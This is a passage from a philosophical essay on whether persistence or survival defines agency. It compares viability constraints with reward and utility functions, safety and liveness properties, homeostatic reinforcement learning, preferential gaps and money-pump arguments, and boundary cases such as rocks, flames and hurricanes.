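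*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves that, in a deterministic system, a large enough finite penalty makes the optimal behaviour also the best that the system could do while never leaving the kernel. This holds if the rewards have an upper limit and failure always comes within some fixed time of leaving the kernel. If there are no other rewards, any penalty above zero is enough.

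In one simulation, a satellite fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range. It earned a reward of 1 per step for being at about the right height, whatever its speed. A satellite moving too fast to recover could still collect this reward on its way to failure, so the penalty for failure had to reach 111 before the satellite avoided failure whenever it could.

A penalty that is big enough to outweigh one temptation may be too small for another. If the forager's bonus were 200, the penalty would have to be about 237. The viability constraint rules out the walk home whatever the bonus. Korsgaard's judge is similar, because a larger bribe makes no difference to her. The critic can reproduce a constraint with a penalty only after finding out how much the agent could gain by breaking it.

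### What a reward can express

The translation from permitted actions to rewards also works for rules that have nothing to do with survival. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that for any rule that allows at least one action in each state, some reward makes exactly the allowed actions optimal. One such reward is 0 for every allowed action and −1 for every other. An agent that always obeys the rule gets 0, the highest possible total, and a single disobedient act lowers its total.

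The critic is right that we can always find a reward to match the permitted actions, but we could do the same for any other rule, even a pointless one. If a rule required the forager to walk whenever it had an even number of units and otherwise to stay or eat, some reward would make obeying that rule optimal, even though obeying it could kill the forager. The existence of a matching reward is therefore weak evidence that survival is the forager's goal.

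Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, proved that rewards depending only on the present state and action cannot express every task. Suppose a forager may take either of two paths to the field but must return by the other. If a reward made both round trips optimal, taking the left path would be optimal both at the nest and in the field. Using the left path both ways would then also be optimal, even though the rule forbids it. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) describes an abstract case with this structure and notes that adding information to the state can solve such problems. Here we would add which path the forager took last.

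Counterexamples of this kind don't help the persistence account, because viability theory specifies the permitted actions separately for each state. Skalse and Abate's other results help it more. They argue that a reward expresses a task properly only if it puts all possible plans in the right order, including the bad ones, since real learners seldom find the best plan. The reward for each step alive fails that stricter test, because it ranks a plan that kills the forager after ten steps above one that kills it after two, while the constraint rules out both.

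No other reward of this type passes the stricter test. Skalse and Abate prove that a reward can't reproduce a pass mark if some plans pass and others fail. This is because a forager can choose between two actions at random, with any odds. As the odds change gradually, the expected total takes every value between a good plan's total and a bad plan's, but a pass mark allows only two grades. Skalse and Abate prove a similar result, apart from a few trivial cases, for an agent that maximises one thing while keeping another above a threshold. A single reward could match that preference only if it were a fixed weighted sum of the two things, and a weighted sum gives an increase in the second thing the same importance whether or not the agent has reached the threshold.

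A utility function over whole lives is more flexible, but it has the same difficulty with risk. If it assigns the same expected utility to a 4% chance of death as to no chance, it must also assign the same to a 6% chance, because expected utility changes in proportion to the probability. A 5% limit, by contrast, allows the first risk and rules out the second. A limit on risk is therefore harder to rewrite as a coarse goal than a limit on outcomes.

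### When nothing is certainly safe

Real animals always run some risk. Suppose an animal has two possible actions at every step, one of which kills it with probability 0.10 and the other with probability 0.01. No course of action guarantees survival, so if we require a guarantee, the viability kernel is empty and neither action is permitted.

An animal that maximises its expected lifetime would take the second action. Always taking the first, with a 0.10 chance of death per step, gives an expected lifetime of 1/0.10 = 10 steps, while always taking the second, with a 0.01 chance, gives 1/0.01 = 100 steps. A coarser goal, with a utility of 1 for living for ever and 0 for anything less, would not settle the choice, because the chance of living for ever is zero either way. The goal of living longer does, but the original constraint did not contain that goal.

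A defender of the persistence account can avoid this goal by limiting the risk. If the animal must keep its chance of death to at most 5% a step, the second action is permitted and the first is not. The animal makes the same choice as the maximiser, but without ranking the risks. Other pairs of actions show that the two rules really are different:

| Risks of death per step | Survival maximiser | Limit of 5% a step |
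|---|---|---|
| 10% and 1% | Takes 1% | Permits only 1% |
| 3% and 1% | Takes 1% | Permits both |
| 10% and 6% | Takes 6% | Permits neither |

Each repair has a drawback. If the defender says the animal maximises its chance of survival, then persistence is an objective, as the critic claimed. That objective is also implausibly strict for real animals, since an animal with no other objective would give up any amount of food or company to reduce its daily risk of death from 1% to 0.9%.

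A limit on risk keeps the difference between constraints and objectives, but someone or something has to set the limit. Even with a limit of 5% a step, an animal that always ran the maximum risk would have only about a 0.6% chance of surviving 100 steps. We could instead require at least a 90% chance of surviving the next ten steps. Repeating the 1% action just meets this requirement, with a 90.4% chance, while repeating the 10% action gives only about 35%. But then we have to justify both the survival probability and the number of steps. Natural selection might explain the limits an organism observes, but not why those limits are the right ones for deciding whether it is an agent.

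The defender could also combine the two rules, so that the animal ignores differences in risk below 5% but minimizes the risk when every option exceeds 5%. The combined rule produces sensible choices in all three rows of the table. In adopting it, the defender concedes that survival becomes an objective in an emergency, though not otherwise.

A limit on risk cannot always be replaced by a penalty for death, although a critic might argue that the two are equivalent. Massiani and colleagues give an example in which a system can either stay where it is and earn nothing or take an action that earns 1 but destroys it. The limit on risk allows it to take the destructive action with a probability of at most 0.1, so the best plan within the limit uses exactly that probability. If we replace the limit with a penalty *p*, the expected return from taking the action with probability *θ* is proportional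 to *θ*(1 − 0.1*p*). The system then does best by always taking the action when *p* is below 10 and never taking it when *p* is above 10. At exactly 10, every probability is equally good, so no penalty makes 0.1 the single best choice.

The system still maximises reward within the limit, so it isn't an agent without goals. But it does show that caring about death to a certain degree is different from setting a limit on its probability.

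### "Never" and "eventually"

Computer scientists distinguish between requirements that something never happen and requirements that something eventually happen, which looks like the distinction between limits and goals. They represent a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states and a property as a set of such sequences. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, define two types of property:

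- **Safety:** something bad never happens. If a run *σ* violates a safety property *P*, then it does so at some identifiable point, after which nothing can put it right: there is an *i* such that *σ*<sub>*i*</sub>*β* ∉ *P* for every continuation *β*, where *σ*<sub>*i*</sub> is the first *i* states of the run.
- **Liveness:** something good eventually happens. However badly a run has begun, it could still satisfy a liveness property *P*: for every finite beginning *α*, there is a continuation *β* such that *αβ* ∈ *P*.

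Survival has a different logical form from a goal like eventually going home. "Never run out of energy" is a safety property, because a forager that violates it does so at a particular step and nothing that happens later can undo the violation. "Go home eventually" is a liveness property, because a forager that has spent 1,000 steps in the field might still go home on the next.

A precarious system can satisfy the safety property "never cease to exist" only by acting. The forager, for example, has to eat at least once in every four steps to avoid running out of energy. The newsletter Computer Things says that a system can satisfy all safety properties by doing nothing. That may be true of a program with a harmless starting state, and a rock can persist for a very long time while idle, but the forager would starve. The persistence theorist can use this difference to explain why a system that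 only has to avoid ceasing to exist can be so active.

However, the distinction doesn't exactly match the one between limits and goals, because any goal with a deadline is a safety property on this definition. Reaching Vienna by evening, for example, is a typical goal, but a traveller who hasn't arrived by then has irreversibly failed. Reaching Vienna eventually, with no deadline, is a liveness property.

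Alpern and Schneider also prove that every property is the combination of a safety property and a liveness property. "Stay alive until you get home, and do get home" combines "never die before getting home" with "get home eventually". More surprisingly, they prove that every property is also the combination of two liveness properties, as long as there is more than one possible state. We can write "never die" as a pair of requirements:

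- Either never die, or eventually be at the nest for ever.
- Either never die, or eventually be in the field for ever.

Each requirement is a liveness property, because however a sequence begins, it could end with the forager at the nest for ever, which meets one requirement, or in the field for ever, which meets the other. (The definition covers all conceivable sequences, including impossible ones in which a dead forager revives.) No sequence can end in both places, so the forager can meet both requirements only by never dying. This rewrites the prohibition as two statements about what must eventually happen, without changing the forager's behaviour. As with rewards, being able to rewrite a limit as a goal doesn't show that the system has that goal.

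### Rewards from bodily needs

So far the critic has supplied the reward from outside. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, derive it from the body's needs. Theories of learning hold that animals seek reward, but sometimes define reward as whatever animals seek. To avoid this circularity, Keramati and Gutkin start from physiological stability, which we can observe independently.

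In their model, an animal's internal state *H* consists of variables such as its temperature and glucose level, and each variable has an ideal value, or set point. The "drive" *D* measures how far the state is from the set points:

*D*(*H*<sub>*t*</sub>) = (Σ<sub>*i*</sub> |*h*<sub>*i*</sub>* − *h*<sub>*i*,*t*</sub>|<sup>*n*</sup>)<sup>1/*m*</sup>

Here *h*<sub>*i*</sub>* is the set point for variable *i*, and *m* and *n* control how quickly the drive grows as the animal gets further from the set point. The reward for an action is how much it reduces the drive: *r*<sub>*t*</sub> = *D*(*H*<sub>*t*</sub>) − *D*(*H*<sub>*t*+1</sub>).

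Keramati and Gutkin prove that an animal that discounts later rewards gets the most reward by keeping its total discounted deviation from the set points as small as possible. If time passes in steps and *γ* is the discount factor, adding up the rewards gives

Σ *γ*<sup>*t*</sup>*r*<sub>*t*</sub> = *D*(*H*<sub>0</sub>) − (1 − *γ*) Σ *γ*<sup>*t*</sup>*D*(*H*<sub>*t*+1</sub>)

The animal's starting point determines the first term on the right. If *γ* is less than 1, the animal can increase its total reward only by reducing the second term, which is its future deviation.

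Suppose an animal starts with a drive of 6. If it eats at once, its drive falls to 0 and stays there, so it gets a reward of 6. If it waits, its drive rises to 9, stays at 9 for a step and then falls to 0, so its rewards are −3, 0 and 9. Without discounting, both courses total 6, and the animal has no reason to avoid waiting, the dangerous one. With a discount factor of 0.9, waiting is worth only about 4.3, so the animal eats at once.

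This formally connects the two accounts of agency, because the same course of action is best whether we describe the animal as seeking reward or as keeping its body stable. The connection doesn't show which description is more basic, but Keramati and Gutkin explain reward in terms of stability. On their account, food is a goal for the animal because the animal needs it, which is a version of the derived-goals claim. Later work, such as *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, has developed the approach further.

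The model also explains some behaviour that a reward for each step alive would not. When the drive grows steeply enough with distance from the set point, food is worth more to a hungrier animal, and the animal avoids risk. For example, if the drive is the square of the deviation, an animal that is 6 units short reduces its drive by 27 with a guaranteed 3 units of food, but by only 18 on average with an even chance of 6 units or none.

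An animal also can't learn to stay alive by dying and trying again. A reward for each step alive stays the same until death, when it is too late to learn. Homeostatic reward gives the animal feedback well before then. In one of Keramati and Gutkin's simulations, an agent that started 30 units from its set point, with no knowledge of which actions were good, never got more than 40 units away in a million trials.

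What an animal finds rewarding can differ from what keeps it alive. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin discuss, thirsty animals learned to peck a new key that delivered water to their mouths. When the same amount of water went straight to the stomach through a tube, they didn't learn to peck the key, although the water met the same need. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that the brain uses taste and smell to estimate how much an outcome will reduce the drive. This would also explain why animals like saccharine, which has no calories. Working for saccharine is evidence that an animal's immediate goal isn't survival, even if animals came to like sweet things because sugar usually helps them survive.

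A set point is also stricter than a limit. Ashby gave blood glucose an acceptable range, with no best value inside it, whereas Keramati and Gutkin's drive ranks every level by its distance from the ideal. If we set the drive to 0 throughout the acceptable range, the equation above would still hold, and the animal would be indifferent among all courses of action that kept it within the range. The animal would still have an objective outside the range, because the drive would rank some states there above others.

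### A utility function for a rock

Defenders of the persistence account reply that if a critic can show that a forager has a goal just by finding a utility function that fits its behaviour, then a rock has goals too. The forum post *Consequentialists* explains how to construct a function that the rock maximises, by assigning, after the fact, a utility of 1 to everything the rock has done and 0 to every other behaviour.

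The post's reply is that agents are systems whose behaviour we can predict with a *simple* utility function. The rock's function is just a list of what the rock did, so a function covering 1,000 steps is as long as the record of those steps and doesn't predict step 1,001. We can predict how a dog would fall by treating it as an ordinary physical object, but we can predict that it will bark at the postman much more easily by thinking about what it wants. This is Dennett's intentional stance with an added simplicity requirement.

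The reply works against the list, but not against survival, which can be stated as a single goal. "The rock tries to exist for as long as possible" is a very short hypothesis, and no observation will refute it, because the rock always does the only thing it can. But the hypothesis adds nothing to our predictions once we know the rock's weight, its hardness and what is pushing on it. With a bacterium, the hypothesis that it is trying to survive helps us predict that it will change direction if we move the sugar, even if we know little about its chemistry.

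*Consequentialists* proposes a practical test: put a hundred-dollar bill on a rock. Almost any agent could use the money, but the rock doesn't react to it and won't stop anyone from taking it. A bacterium would also fail this test, so we have to offer each system something it could use. To know that we should offer a bacterium sugar, we already need some idea of what keeps it alive. The test may therefore depend on the kind of facts that a persistence account starts from.

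The same objection applies to constraints, because anyone can invent a constraint that permits exactly what a rock did and forbids everything else. To win the argument, either side has to show that its vocabulary predicts something, not just that it fits.

An animal that has survival as a goal should behave differently from one that treats survival as a limit. Suppose that a mouse has to cross open ground to reach its favourite food, and that experimenters gradually raise the risk it perceives from predators. If the mouse cares only about survival and has safe food at home, it should never cross. If it weighs survival against other goals, it should need better food to persuade it to cross as the risk rises, even when the risk is still small. If survival is a limit, increases in risk should make no difference until they reach a threshold, after which no amount of food should persuade it to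 cross. Real results might be less clear, since a mouse could misjudge the risk or have a threshold that varies from day to day. But whether persistence is a goal would then be partly an empirical question, and the answer might differ between mice, bacteria and judges.

### Viability compared with utility

Even a graded measure of survival, such as Kolchinsky and Wolpert's viability function, need not be a goal. The scientist chooses this function, much as other theorists choose a utility function, but Kolchinsky and Wolpert give three reasons to treat viability and utility functions differently.

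Kolchinsky and Wolpert's first reason for distinguishing viability functions from utility functions is that a viability function should apply to any physical system, including a rock, a city or a galaxy, while a utility function usually applies only to a particular situation. This helps answer the critic who says that persistence is itself a goal. If we can measure how well a rock has lasted without implying that it wanted to last, we can do the same for a cell. But a measure that applies equally to rocks and cells can't explain what makes the cell an agent. For that, Kolchinsky and Wolpert rely on the information the cell uses to maintain itself.

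Proponents of defining agents by persistence point out that an agent acting over time must almost always keep existing to achieve high utility, whatever its utility function. A good viability function should capture this requirement. Defenders of the standard view agree that agents almost always need to survive, but they conclude that survival is a means to an agent's goals. Survival isn't always required, however, since a honeybee may achieve its goal better by stinging to defend its colony and dying than by surviving.

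Kolchinsky and Wolpert hope that scientists will be able to work out a system's viability function objectively, for example from its attractors, the states towards which it and its environment tend to move. The system's own dynamics would then determine what counts as persisting. But death is also an attractor, which is why Barandiaran and Rama did not define goals this way. The method would therefore also need a criterion for which attractors count as the organism's survival.

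### Disguised maximisers

Contributors to online discussions of artificial intelligence have put the objection as a dilemma for "homeostatic" agents, which have several drives that switch on when something runs low and switch off when the need is met. A person short of water, for example, might write articles to earn money to buy it, and stop when she has enough. They argue that if such an agent tries to lower the chance of future imbalance, or to extend the time it stays in balance, it is really a maximiser with no natural stopping point, and that if it doesn't, it is weak, because it reacts only to present disturbances and can't bring about results distant in space or time.

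The first half of the dilemma overlooks agents that plan ahead but stop at a threshold. An animal could store food whenever it predicts more than a 10% chance of starving during the winter, and stop when the chance falls to 9%. The animal would lower the chance of future imbalance without minimising it. Defenders of homeostatic agents describe these agents' drives in roughly this way, and add that an agent with several such drives has no reason to put one above the others.

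This answer becomes weaker the further ahead the agent has to look. To have a 90% chance of surviving 100 steps, an agent must keep its average risk to about 0.1% a step. To have the same chance of surviving 10,000 steps, it must keep the risk to about 0.001%. The longer the period, the closer the agent must come to removing every risk it can, and it may need more resources to do so. Over a long enough period, an agent that only has to reach a set chance of survival may behave very much like one that maximises its survival. The persistence theorist can avoid this by choosing a shorter period, but then has to explain why that period is the right one.

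The second half of the dilemma assumes that an agent can have large and distant effects only by steering the world towards some target state. One reply is that evolution has transformed the planet without a target, and that companies often look for any niche they can fit rather than one fixed in advance. Whether evolution is an agent is debatable, so the evolution example shows only that large effects don't require a target. Critics also argue that rivals could exploit a homeostatic agent by tampering with the signals that switch its drives on and off. Defenders answer that rivals can also exploit a maximiser wherever its model of the world is wrong.

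Even if homeostatic agents turn out to be weak, they could still be agents. A bacterium can have very little effect beyond its immediate surroundings, yet most theorists who define agency by persistence regard it as an agent.

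## How an agent chooses among options that all preserve it

The forager from viability theory has two permitted actions in four of its states. In the field with 4 units of energy, for example, it can eat or walk home, and the survival constraint doesn't determine which it does.

A critic can turn this into a dilemma. If something ranks eating above walking, the account has reintroduced an objective, and survival only limits how the forager pursues it. If nothing ranks them, the forager's behaviour looks arbitrary, and it is unclear why we should call it a choice. The problem extends beyond rare ties, because the safer an agent is, the more its constraints permit. A successful agent may therefore spend most of its life doing things that its constraints don't explain.

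Tsiokos requires an agent to have at least two feasible policies that would lead to measurably different futures outside it. This explains why it helps a definition of agency if constraints leave more than one option open, but not why an agent takes one permitted action rather than another.

Some economists deny that anyone can act without a ranking. *Must Austrians Embrace Indifference* quotes Murray Rothbard's claim that a person who is really indifferent between two alternatives "cannot and will not choose between them". If Rothbard is right, a forager that walks must have preferred walking. Theories of revealed preference also infer preferences from choices. In an example from *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025), a shopper buys 3 apples and 4 oranges when she could have had 5 apples and 2 oranges for the same money, and is therefore taken to prefer what she bought. But this inference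 assumes that her preferences are complete, so nothing she did could have shown that she had no preference. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) notes that people have often defended completeness by arguing that everyone eventually has to choose, but that several leading decision theorists have denied that rationality requires it.

### Picking and settling for enough

Sunstein's *Picking vs. Choosing* credits the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser with a distinction that avoids Rothbard's conclusion. We choose among options when our selection is "determined by the differences in one's preferences over them", and we pick when we are indifferent. Ullmann-Margalit gives the example of a shopper facing a row of identical cans of soup, who has a reason to take a can but no reason to take one rather than another.

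The forager's behaviour can be arbitrary in the same limited way. Survival explains why it eats or walks instead of doing something fatal, even if it doesn't explain why it eats instead of walking.

Something must still cause the shopper to take a particular can. According to *The Concept of Picking*, when reasons don't single out an option, the agent has to rely on a causal process unrelated to reasons. Perhaps her hand goes to the nearest can. A critic might say that she therefore ranks nearer cans higher, but we can test this by swapping the nearest can with another while she isn't looking. If she ranked the original can higher, she would reach past the other to get it. If she is only picking, she takes whichever is now nearest and loses nothing by her own standards.

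The economist Herbert Simon's idea of satisficing is similar. A satisficer examines options one at a time and takes the first that is good enough. In a 1956 paper, Simon described a simple organism that needs only food and wanders at random until it sees some, then goes to it. He concluded that such an organism needs no utility function to have a good chance of surviving. If our forager is at the nest with 4 units, it stays if it considers staying first and walks if it considers walking first, because both are permitted. A ranking would give the same result in either order.

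Simon also thought that people raise their standards when good options are easy to find. For example, a flat-hunter who keeps seeing nice flats becomes harder to please. If standards rise far enough, a satisficer behaves much like a maximiser, so satisficing works best as an answer to the dilemma when the standard is fixed, as survival is.

Picking seems a poor description of some larger decisions, such as whether to emigrate. Ullmann-Margalit uses the word "opting" for decisions that are likely to change a person's beliefs and values so much that she becomes a different person. These decisions are hard for a persistence account of persons to handle. If a person's identity includes her values, her constraints forbid opting. If it doesn't, her constraints don't help her make the most important decisions of her life.

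### Options on a par

Many hard decisions are between options that differ in ways the agent cares about. Suppose a shopper has no preference between 3 apples with 4 oranges and 1 apple with 7 oranges. She likes oranges, but she still has no preference when we add an eighth orange to the second bundle. If she had been indifferent between the original bundles, the extra orange would have made her prefer the second, so she instead has what decision theorists call a preferential gap.

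The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that options like these can be "on a par", meaning that they are comparable, but neither is better and they aren't equally good. She also thinks that a person can create a new reason to pursue one of them by committing to it. Someone torn between two careers might commit to law, and her clients' interests then matter to her in a way they didn't before. She now has an objective, but it resulted from her choice rather than causing it. This resembles Korsgaard's view that people make themselves who they are by choosing.

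A gap needn't prevent a rational choice. In *Small amendment arguments*, van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) studied the reasoning behind the extra-orange test and found that it need not reveal a barrier to rational choice.

Parity doesn't help the forager, however, because we can't run the test on an agent that only needs to stay in its kernel. If it is safe either way, an extra unit of energy is not an improvement. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, notes that gaps and indifference are hard to tell apart in practice unless they respond differently to improvements. An agent with only a survival constraint may as well be indifferent among all its permitted actions, which is the two-grade ranking that critics say it had all along. Gaps are more useful for describing agents that, like people, care about several things within their limits.

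### Habit and character

Another answer is that an agent keeps doing what it was doing until it nears a limit, as in Aubin's inertia principle. If two foragers are at the nest with 3 units each, the one that has been staying there will stay again, and the one that has just walked home from the field will walk straight back. They are in the same state and have the same two options, so no ranking of where those options lead can explain both choices.

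The critic can restore a ranking by including the past in the description of each outcome, so that "at the nest after staying" and "at the nest after walking" count as different results. But Gustafsson observes that if there were no limit on such redescription, any sequence of choices would satisfy any requirement of rationality. He holds that two outcomes should count as different only if a rational agent could care about the difference. He uses this principle against people who try to avoid his arguments by redescribing their options, and it also counts against a critic who finds a hidden preference behind every habit.

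An objective can also make an agent's behaviour vary. A maximum occupancy agent sometimes walks and sometimes eats in the same state because it maximises variety. So unpredictable behaviour doesn't show that an agent has no ranking of its options.

A better test is whether the agent will give something up to keep its habit. Consider a judge who can hear either of two cases first and always picks the older one. If she switches when given the slightest reason, her habit only broke a tie and did not rank the cases. If she hears the older case first even when it means missing lunch, she cares about the order, and her habit has become an objective or a constraint. Much of what we call character involves sacrifices of this kind, so it does more than break ties. A generous person, for example, gives even when she has some reason to keep the money.

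### Trading in a circle

The standard argument against preferential gaps is that they allow others to exploit us. Elliott Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) discusses an example that goes back to Chang. A woman has no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album, and still has none if we add a dollar to the egg, even though she prefers the egg with a dollar to the egg alone.

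She starts with the egg and a dollar. A trader offers her the album in exchange for both, and since she doesn't prefer them to the album, she may accept. He then offers her the egg for the album, and again she may accept. She now has the egg without the dollar, which is worse than what she started with, even though she knew about both offers in advance.

The trader can't rely on this, because she might keep the album. Gustafsson therefore constructs a version in which, he argues, rationality requires her to lose money. Adapted to this example, she starts with the egg and knows that she will get up to four offers:

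1. Pay $1 to keep the egg and end the trading, or continue.
2. Pay $2 to keep the egg and end the trading, or continue.
3. Swap the egg for the album and end the trading, or continue.
4. Keep the egg for nothing, or swap it for the album and pay $1.

We work backwards from the last offer, assuming that a difference of a few dollars never makes her prefer the egg to the album or the album to the egg. At offer 4 she has no preference, so she might do either. At offer 3, continuing could leave her with the album less $1, which is worse than taking the album now, and it can't lead to anything she prefers to the album, so she should take the album. At offer 2 she expects to end up with the album if she continues, and she has no preference between that and paying $2 for the egg, so she might do either. At offer 1, continuing could lead her to pay $2 for the egg, and it can't lead to anything she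 prefers to paying $1 for it, so she should pay the $1. Yet she could have kept the egg for nothing by continuing three times and then declining the last swap.

The argument depends on two principles. The first is a rule of precaution, under which an agent shouldn't take a step that could lead to something worse and can't lead to anything better. The second is decision-tree separability, under which only the options still ahead affect whether a choice is rational.

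### Remembering what one turned down

Thornley replies that agents with gaps can adopt a policy of never choosing an option they consider worse than one they have already turned down. In the two-step trade, the woman gave up the egg plus a dollar, so she won't accept the egg alone and keeps the album. In Gustafsson's version, if she declines to pay $1, she won't pay $2 later, and if she passes up the album, she won't take the album minus $1. She ends up with either the egg or the album and pays nothing.

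The policy also never makes her act against a preference, if her preferences are transitive and she foresees the offers. Suppose she turned down A and must now choose between B and C. The policy rules out B because it is worse than A, and leaves C. Choosing C would go against her preferences only if she preferred B to C. But then C would also be worse than A, so she would have foreseen that turning down A could only lead to something worse, and she would have taken A.

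Not every policy for handling gaps works as well. *Why Not Subagents* considers John Wentworth's suggestion to trade only for something you strictly prefer. This stops the circular trade but can also prevent a gain. If the woman has the egg, the trader might offer to swap it for the album, and then to swap the album for the egg plus a dollar. She refuses the first swap because she doesn't strictly prefer the album, so she never gets the dollar. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* gives theorems that support Thornley's view that agents with gaps can avoid such losses.

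Gustafsson's book, which appeared before Thornley's post, discusses a similar policy of sticking to a plan unless one prefers to abandon it. Gustafsson objects that when the woman reaches offer 4, the free album is no longer available, so it is hard to see why having turned it down should matter to her. He regards it as a sunk cost. *Money Pump Arguments assume Memoryless Agents* disputes separability, the principle behind this objection, because separability prevents an agent from using its memory of what it has passed up.

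Precaution seems harder to defend than separability. Gustafsson holds that his argument for it is just as plausible if the woman is certain what she will do later. But if she knows she will decline the last swap, she has no reason to pay a dollar now to stop herself from accepting it. Gustafsson may be right that breaking the policy at offer 4 would not be irrational. Thornley needs only the weaker claim that she can keep to the policy, because the trader gets nothing if she does.

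A comment on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* raises a different worry, that an agent with this policy picks once and from then on acts as if its preferences were complete. After the woman gives up the egg and dollar for the album, an observer could predict her next refusal by assuming she values the album at least as much as what she gave up. But an identical woman who had declined the first offer would seem to have the opposite ranking. Each apparent ranking is inferred from what the woman picked, so it can't explain why the two picked differently.

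Gaps also have a cost that doesn't depend on traders. Suppose an animal cares about food and rest but has no fixed rate of exchange between them. It can keep what it has or take a gamble with two equally likely results:

- It gains 4 units of food and loses 2 of rest.
- It loses 2 units of food and gains 4 of rest.

The animal prefers neither result to what it has now. But the gamble gains it an average of one unit each of food and rest, so gambling has a higher expected value however we weigh one against the other. Gaps in preferences are commonly modeled with a set of utility functions, one for each weighting, and on that model the animal should gamble. This conflicts with Negative Dominance, a principle under which you can prefer one gamble to another only if you prefer some result of the first to some result of the second. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023)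 shows that when preferences have gaps over a rich enough range of options, Negative Dominance is incompatible with Independence, one of the conditions of the expected-utility theorem. Someone with such gaps has to give up one of these plausible principles, though both are compatible with complete preferences.

### Draining the forager

The woman loses a dollar she wanted. An agent that only respects constraints has no such preference for a trader to exploit, but it can lose much more.

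Suppose a trader visits the forager after every step and asks for energy, offering nothing in return. The forager may refuse or hand over any amount that leaves it in its kernel. Suppose it happens to hand over as much as it can. In the field with 4 units, it gives away 3 and has 1 left. It must then eat, which brings it back to 3 units, and it gives away 2. From then on, the trader collects everything the forager eats, which is 2 units per step.

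Thornley's policy doesn't prevent this, because it forbids options that the agent itself prefers less than ones it turned down, and this forager doesn't prefer having 4 units to having 1. For the same reason, the trader hasn't caught it in a money pump. A money pump makes an agent give up something it cares about to get what it could have kept without that loss. If food never fails, the forager survives forever either way, so it has lost nothing by its own standard.

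The losses matter if eating can fail. Suppose each attempt to eat has a 1% chance of failing and costing the forager 1 unit instead. A drained forager dies at the first failure, so it lasts 100 steps on average. One that starts in the field with 4 units, eats at every step and gives nothing away lasts about 100 million steps on average, because it dies only when a run of failures uses up its whole reserve.

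Whether the drained forager is irrational then depends on what counts as survival for it. If it aims to live as long as possible, giving energy away is a mistake, but survival is then an objective. If it only has to keep its risk of death below 5% a step, a risk of 1% is acceptable. If it is adaptive in Di Paolo's sense, it would resist giving energy away once it neared its limits, but it might not resist giving away the first unit.

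Calling the drained forager irrational assumes that it should want more than its constraint requires. We might admire a person who gives away everything she doesn't need, rather than call her irrational. Even without that assumption, draining has a disadvantage, because it leaves the forager with less protection against anything its model left out.

The forager could avoid most of this loss without ranking its options. It could adopt a stricter limit, such as never giving energy away if that would leave it with fewer than 3 units, though the trader could still take anything above that. It could instead refuse all trades while it is safe, which would protect its whole reserve but, like Wentworth's policy, would also make it turn down gifts.

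### Competition

Gustafsson's argument is about what rationality requires, and he says he isn't trying to show that people with cyclic preferences are likely to suffer for them. A different argument for maximising is that agents without rankings will lose to agents that have them, but whether they do depends on the environment.

Suppose several foragers live in a field where the food occasionally fails for three steps in a row. A forager that enters such a famine with 4 units of energy comes out with 1, and any that enters with less dies. After a few famines, most of the survivors will be foragers that keep their reserves full. Some may want as much energy as possible, some may have a strict limit, and some may have a habit of eating whenever they can. They all survive the famines equally well, so competition for survival can favour large reserves without favouring foragers that have objectives.

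A rival that keeps taking more is harder to deal with because it can change which states are safe. If it strips the field of food, the forager's viability kernel becomes empty, so a forager that waits until its own energy runs low will act too late. If the forager's model included the rival, letting the rival take over the field would no longer be a permitted action. The forager would have to defend its food supply even though it had no wish for a larger one. If the rival also kept getting stronger, the forager might have to keep matching it, and would then be hard to distinguish by its behaviour from an agent that wanted as much as it could get.

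Defenders of the derived-goals claim can accept this result, since the forager would be seeking energy only to survive. The result is more awkward for the no-goals claim, because the longer the contest lasts, the fewer options the forager's constraint leaves open and the more useful it is to predict the forager's behaviour by supposing that it wants energy. But where food is steady and there are no rivals or traders, a forager with 1 unit in the field can last as long as one with 4.

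## Cases the definition wrongly includes or excludes

The forager is an easy case for a persistence account because it has to act to stay alive. Rocks and honeybees are harder cases. A good definition would exclude a rock, which isn't an agent even though it lasts far longer than any forager, and include a honeybee, which seems to be acting even when she delivers the sting that kills her.

### Rocks, flames and hurricanes

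Persistence theorists require an agent to contribute to its own persistence, because if lasting as the same thing were enough, rocks would count as highly successful agents despite doing nothing to maintain themselves. The biologists Sonia Sultan and Armin Moczek and the philosopher Denis Walsh, quoted in Quanta Magazine, define biological agency as a living system's capacity to take part in its own persistence by regulating its structures and activities in response to the conditions it meets.

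A more exact reason to exclude the rock is that it doesn't depend on its own activity to hold together, so it isn't precarious. Requiring precariousness also excludes the thermostat and the chess program, which survive being switched off. But it doesn't exclude a candle flame, which goes out when the burning stops, or a hurricane, which dies away once it stops drawing heat from the sea.

*I Act Therefore I Live?* (Tomczyk, 2024) describes a condition from the theorist Howard Pattee that would exclude both. Pattee held that a system acts only if it can select between alternatives, since otherwise its movements are just successive states of a process that follows physical laws. But a bacterium's tumbling follows from its chemistry and from chance, so it isn't obvious that the bacterium has alternatives in a sense that the flame lacks. Tomczyk observes that Pattee's condition presupposes a source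 of causation beyond law-governed dynamics, which is a strong assumption to make in order to exclude a candle flame.

Adaptivity assumes less, since it requires only that a system detect when it is heading towards its limits and turn back. A flame recovers its shape after a puff of wind, but nothing in it detects that it is going out or switches on a response. A hurricane also fails this requirement, because it doesn't steer back out to sea when it drifts towards land.

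An engineer could build an adaptive flame. In many older gas heaters, a small pilot flame heats a thermocouple, which turns the heat into an electric current that holds open the valve feeding the flame. Suppose the engineer alters the valve so that it opens wider when the current starts to fall and narrows again when the flame recovers. The heater now detects and corrects the decline of a precarious flame, but few people would call the result an agent.

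A theorist can exclude the heater by requiring an agent to make and repair the structures that channel its own processes. The pilot flame didn't make its valve and can't replace a corroded thermocouple. A candle flame fails too, since it burns up its wick. The hurricane is a less clear case, because its spinning winds help draw in the moist air that keeps them spinning. A defender would probably answer that the winds are the flow itself, whereas a membrane or a heart is a separate structure that channels a flow.

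| Case | Precarious? | Adaptive? | Makes its own constraints? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | No | No | No |
| Thermostat | No | Corrects the room, not itself | No |
| Chess program | No | No | No |
| Candle flame | Yes | No | No |
| Hurricane | Yes | No | Probably not |
| Altered pilot light | Yes | Yes | No |
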